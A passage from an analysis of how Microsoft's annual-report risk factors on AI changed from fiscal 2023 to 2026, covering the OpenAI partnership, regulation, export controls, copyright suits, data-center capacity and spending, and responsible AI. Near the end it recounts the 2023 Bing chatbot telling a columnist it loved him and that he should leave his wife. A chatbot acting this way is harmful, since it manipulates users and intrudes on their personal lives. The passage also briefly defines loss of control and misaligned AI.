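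In Item 1 of all four reports, Microsoft also states that its research and development does not materially depend on any one license or contract with an outside company. This is harder to reconcile with the partnership, because Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, which it used under a license. The statement may be defensible if Microsoft believed it could substitute other models or its own without serious damage, but Microsoft does not give that explanation. An investor trying to judge how badly a break with OpenAI would hurt Microsoft gets this general reassurance and a general warning in Item 1A.

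### The fiscal 2026 report

Microsoft did not restore the names in its July 2026 filing. The AI sentence in Item 1 is the same as in fiscal 2025 apart from a hyphen in "open-source", and the filing still includes the phrase "AI-first application companies".

In its risk factors, Microsoft now lists "frontier model providers", companies that develop the most advanced AI models, among the competitors to its AI offerings. OpenAI and Anthropic both fit this description. The term is more informative than "emerging competitors", which Item 1 still uses and which could mean almost any young company.

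In a new paragraph, Microsoft also writes that its AI strategy "depends in part on strategic relationships with third parties" that supply models and other technology. Many of these partners compete with Microsoft, and some are significant Azure customers. Microsoft's AI products could become less competitive if a partner's priorities, the contracts or Microsoft's access to the technology change. A partner might also buy less computing power than Microsoft expects.

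The paragraph names nobody, but it closely describes OpenAI's position as a model supplier, a competitor and a very large cloud customer. It explains the risk much better than the fiscal 2025 report does, because it shows how trouble with one partner could harm Microsoft's products and its cloud revenue at the same time. Microsoft still kept the sentence in Item 1 that says it does not depend materially on any single license.

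In the older risk factor on alliances, Microsoft replaced the reference to January 2023 with a statement that it has a "long-term strategic partnership with OpenAI" and kept the warning about limited control. Microsoft previously warned only that an acquisition might be challenged after completion. It now says that its transactions and arrangements "have been and may be" subject to legal and regulatory challenge, but does not identify the challenges.

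The sentence about early termination or renegotiation is unchanged, although Microsoft and OpenAI had rewritten their agreement in October 2025 and amended it in April 2026. A new statement at the start of the risk factors may be meant for cases like this. Microsoft writes there that it mentions past events only as examples, and that readers should not take the section as a statement about whether a risk has already occurred.

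## What does the filing say about AI regulation, data-center capacity and responsible AI?

Microsoft discusses AI regulation, data-center capacity and responsible AI in separate parts of its fiscal 2025 risk factors and doesn't estimate the likelihood or cost of any of these risks. Its year-to-year changes to the wording and the spending figures elsewhere in the filing are more informative.

### AI laws

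Microsoft lists seven areas of law, including AI, that could raise its costs or force it to change its products. In a three-sentence entry on AI, it says that new rules could "increase costs or restrict opportunity" and that the EU's AI Act may affect the models and services it offers in Europe. It also names four areas of AI regulation: the development and deployment of AI, the safety of frontier models, transparency, and content provenance, meaning ways to show where content came from and whether AI made it.

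In its fiscal 2023 report, Microsoft described the EU's AI Act as a proposal that might affect its "AI services". It changed the phrase to "AI models and services" in 2024, the year the EU adopted the law. The final Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which may explain why Microsoft added "models". Both reports mentioned AI in the same sentence as content moderation. Microsoft first gave AI a separate entry, with the four areas, in fiscal 2025.

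The fiscal 2025 report also dropped the fiscal 2024 report's mention of President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Microsoft named no other US rule on AI safety in its place.

The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, three days after Microsoft filed its report, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The EU has moved to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is generally 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or about $8.5 billion based on Microsoft's fiscal 2025 figures. A fine of that size is unlikely. The AI entry in Microsoft's report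 does not mention these dates or penalties.

Microsoft's earlier warning was mostly about the cost of complying with rules, particularly in Europe. The fiscal 2026 warning is much broader. It warns that governments may restrict the development, deployment, availability or cross-border use of advanced models for reasons of safety, cybersecurity or national security, and such restrictions could keep a model off the market altogether. Microsoft also added AI companions and digital replicas, which imitate a real person's voice or appearance, to its list of regulatory areas.

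### Export controls

The fiscal 2025 report mentions the AI Diffusion Rule in its entry on trade. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025 to control where advanced AI chips could go. Close US allies faced few limits, countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off, and most other countries faced caps on their chip imports. A large US cloud company could get approval to build abroad more freely if it kept at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

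The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Microsoft still warns that a replacement could harm its business. It also says that shifting export controls and tariffs could raise its costs, create doubt about the continuity of its products and speed up "sovereignty initiatives", in which governments and customers try to depend less on foreign technology.

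Microsoft had publicly criticized the rule, so its end was partly good news for the company. But a data center lasts for decades, and it is hard to choose a country for one without knowing whether chips can be shipped there. Microsoft was also trying to sell to customers with these concerns. On the earnings call the day it filed the report, Nadella promoted a new Microsoft Sovereign Cloud (Microsoft, 2025).

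In the fiscal 2026 version, Microsoft says that tariffs, export controls and disagreements over sanctions have already increased its operating costs, but it doesn't give an amount.

### Copyright claims

In its fiscal 2023 annual report, Microsoft warned in general terms that others might accuse it of infringing their intellectual property, without mentioning AI. The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train models. In its fiscal 2024 and 2025 reports, Microsoft referred to "current copyright infringement and other claims arising from AI training and output".

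Microsoft says it might have to pay for data or licenses on worse terms than it could get now, redesign products or stop selling them, pay damages, or cover customers' losses under promises it has made to them. Those promises became more important in September 2023, when Microsoft said it would defend business customers against copyright suits over the output of its Copilot products, subject to conditions. A court ruling on AI output could therefore cost Microsoft money even if the defendant were one of its customers.

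This is the most concrete legal warning about AI because it concerns existing lawsuits. In fiscal 2026, Microsoft still described the claims as current and added "inference" (running a trained model) to the activities they concern.

### What data centers depend on

Microsoft writes that its data centers need predictable energy, networking supplies, buildable land with the necessary permits, and servers, including graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Environmental rules, the shift to clean energy or geopolitical disruption could make any of these more expensive or harder to get.

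Only a few suppliers make some of the components, and Microsoft's competitors buy from them too. Much of the hardware is assembled in Asia, where disruptions could affect supply. If parts arrive late, Microsoft may lose sales or lack the capacity to run and develop its products. A shortage of power, water, storage or computing capacity could make its services worse, drive away users and advertisers, and lead to contract claims or regulatory action.

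Most of this was already in the fiscal 2023 report, and Microsoft's later edits were small, though all gave more weight to supply. Before fiscal 2025, its main changes were to add water to the possible shortages and mention the growing demand for AI services. It also moved component supply to the start of a risk factor that had begun with defects in products such as the Xbox. In fiscal 2025, it changed that risk factor's heading from "quality or supply problems" to "supply or quality problems".

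### The money behind the warning

Microsoft's spending changed much faster than the wording of its annual reports. The table compares the cash Microsoft spent on property and equipment, mostly data centers and servers, with the cash its business generated.

| Fiscal year | Additions to property and equipment | Cash from operations | Share of that cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $28.1 billion | $87.6 billion | 32% |
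| 2024 | $44.5 billion | $118.5 billion | 38% |
| 2025 | $64.6 billion | $136.2 billion | 47% |
| 2026 | $115.9 billion | $182.9 billion | 63% |

These figures leave out much of what Microsoft obtains through finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. For the June 2025 quarter, for example, Microsoft reported capital expenditure of $24.2 billion but paid only $17.1 billion in cash for property and equipment, and finance leases made up most of the difference.

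At the end of June 2025, Microsoft also had $32.1 billion of construction commitments, $110.0 billion of purchase commitments, mainly for data centers, and $178.7 billion of future lease payments. The lease payments include interest, and some are for offices and other property. Together these obligations came to $320.8 billion, more than a year's revenue. A year later, Microsoft reported $672.1 billion in the same three categories, including $443.5 billion of lease payments.

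Too much capacity could become as serious a problem for Microsoft as too little, because the company would still owe much of this money if demand for AI fell. Its purchase commitments include take-or-pay contracts, which require payment whether or not the buyer takes the goods, and most of the lease payments are more than a year away.

### Shortages on the earnings call

Executives were more direct on the earnings call on 30 July 2025. According to Microsoft's transcript, Hood said demand still exceeded supply, even though the company had opened more data-center capacity during the quarter. She expected the shortage to last through the first half of fiscal 2026, which ended in December 2025. In January she had thought supply and demand would be better balanced by June, and now she hoped they would be by December. Nadella said Microsoft had added more than two gigawatts of capacity in a year.

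In the risk factors filed that day, Microsoft described inadequate capacity as a possibility. Anyone who read only those pages could have missed that customers already wanted more than Microsoft could supply. The wording probably did little harm to investors, because Hood's remarks were public and Azure's revenue still grew 39 percent that quarter, even with the shortage holding it back.

It also helps explain why Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new capacity, which let Microsoft turn down work it couldn't accommodate.

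Hood defended the spending by pointing to $368 billion of contracted business that Microsoft had yet to deliver. This is good evidence of demand, but it covers Microsoft's cloud products in general, and she did not say how much came from AI developers. Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked about the risk that AI developers might build their own infrastructure or become competitors. Nadella answered that large, demanding customers had always helped to shape new platforms, and that Microsoft also tracked the spread of smaller applications. He did not explain what Microsoft would do with the capacity if one of the largest customers left.

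Two of Hood's expectations proved too optimistic. In July 2026, Microsoft was still writing about managing "infrastructure capacity constraints". Hood had also said that capital expenditure would grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025, but growth, measured by cash additions to property and equipment, rose from 45 percent to 80 percent.

### Capacity in the fiscal 2026 report

Microsoft rewrote the capacity warnings in fiscal 2026. The company says critical components "are in short supply" and that it has already experienced supply constraints, including shortages of chips, networking equipment, and power and cooling systems. It may have to sign long-term contracts or pay above market prices to get these components.

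Microsoft now devotes a paragraph to electricity, warning that power grids in many regions are under strain and that delays in connecting to them could limit new data centers. It also says that it faces local opposition and state and local moratoriums, and that opponents increasingly coordinate across jurisdictions. In fiscal 2025, it mentioned the need for permits but not the possibility of opposition. It has also added a warning about shortages of skilled construction workers and technicians.

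In 2020, Microsoft set goals to become carbon negative, water positive and zero waste by 2030. In its fiscal 2025 report, the company warned that it might miss these goals but did not identify AI as a cause. In its fiscal 2026 report, it says that AI has raised its energy use and emissions, making the goals harder to meet.

The new report also covers the risk of building too much. In fiscal 2024, Microsoft warned that revenue might not keep up with its infrastructure investments. It now says that it is investing before the revenue has fully developed, that customers may move AI work elsewhere, and that unused facilities could lead to write-downs. This describes the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments much better.

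### The harms listed under responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is Microsoft's term for its internal principles and rules for building and using AI. The main risk factor on responsible AI in Microsoft's fiscal 2025 annual report covers AI made "by Microsoft or others, including our strategic partner, OpenAI". A failure in a model that OpenAI trained could therefore damage Microsoft's reputation or lead to legal claims against Microsoft.

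The filing warns that algorithms and training methods may be flawed, and that datasets may be too broad, too small, biased or inaccurate. The output may be offensive, illegal, inaccurate or harmful. Poor practices at Microsoft or another developer could cause incidents that hurt individuals, customers or society, or that make people less willing to use AI. Customers may also use or adapt a system in ways Microsoft did not intend, and the AI Microsoft offers may conflict with the company's responsible AI policies.

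Microsoft says people may need to review what goes into a system and what comes out, "including for agentic AI systems that can take actions autonomously". These systems, usually called agents, can do things like change files or send messages, so an error can do damage before anyone reads the output. Microsoft does not say which actions need review or who is responsible for reviewing them.

The table shows the main changes to this risk factor since fiscal 2023.

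| Fiscal year | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Inaccurate output; current copyright claims; AI that conflicts with Microsoft's policies | No major warning |
| 2025 | Inaccurate training data; review of inputs; agents; diverging approaches among countries | The names of the EU AI Act and US executive order; the word "copyright" |
| 2026 | Harmful dependence on AI companions; product liability; problems already experienced | OpenAI's name; a sentence on AI making customers more productive |

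The removals in fiscal 2025 were partly reorganization, since Microsoft still discussed the AI Act and copyright claims elsewhere in the risk factors. But in a neighboring risk factor, it deleted the statement that its products "may increasingly affect personal health and safety", while keeping a warning that customers may use its AI in high-risk situations. Microsoft did not explain the deletion, and the risk had hardly decreased.

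Microsoft made the most important edit in fiscal 2026. It had previously described what would happen "if" its AI had unintended consequences or conflicted with its policies, but it now says "We have experienced, and expect to continue to experience" such cases. It describes none of them. At least one well-known case happened long before this admission. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited the length of conversations soon afterward.

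### Loss of control and misaligned systems

Microsoft does not mention loss of control or misaligned AI in this risk factor in any of the four years. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, and a misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Microsoft does use the word "misalignment" in its fiscal 2026 risk factors, but to refer to building the wrong amount of data-center capacity.

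The closest warning in the fiscal 2025 filing is about agents that act autonomously. The filing also mentions "frontier model safety" in its entry on AI law, but only as a subject of regulation. In fiscal 2026, Microsoft added AI "system behavior" to the possible sources of legal claims. This wording could cover both an agent that evades its instructions and a chatbot that gives a rude answer.

The filing's omission of loss of control is not good evidence that Microsoft considers the risk negligible. Microsoft may have thought it too remote or speculative to include, but that explanation is incomplete, because the filing lists other unlikely disasters, including a major earthquake, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had terms that depended on the arrival of AGI. A more practical explanation is that the warning about harm to "individuals, customers, or society" is already broad enough to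 protect Microsoft legally.

### Is the text boilerplate?

Much of the filing's language on AI risk is generic. Microsoft has warned that AI algorithms may be flawed and datasets biased since its fiscal 2018 report, years before ChatGPT. The company has a legal reason to list risks broadly, and its AI warnings contain no incident counts, test results or cost estimates. Almost any large AI company could publish the same list of harms, so it is little help in comparing Microsoft with its rivals.

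The edits are more useful, and research on annual reports supports paying attention to them. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, found that US companies that made larger changes to their reports tended to have lower stock returns afterward, and that changes to risk factors were especially informative. This is an average across many companies, so it does not show that any particular edit by Microsoft was bad news.

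Many of Microsoft's edits also came after the events behind them were public. Investors knew about the New York Times lawsuit seven months before Microsoft mentioned AI copyright claims in an annual report, and they had heard about the capacity shortage on earnings calls. The changes from "may" to "have" are still useful because they commit Microsoft to a statement about the past that investors can check. The fiscal 2025 text on capacity and responsible AI was weak by that standard. It described problems with both mainly as future possibilities, although Microsoft already had a capacity shortage and at least one widely reported chatbot failure.
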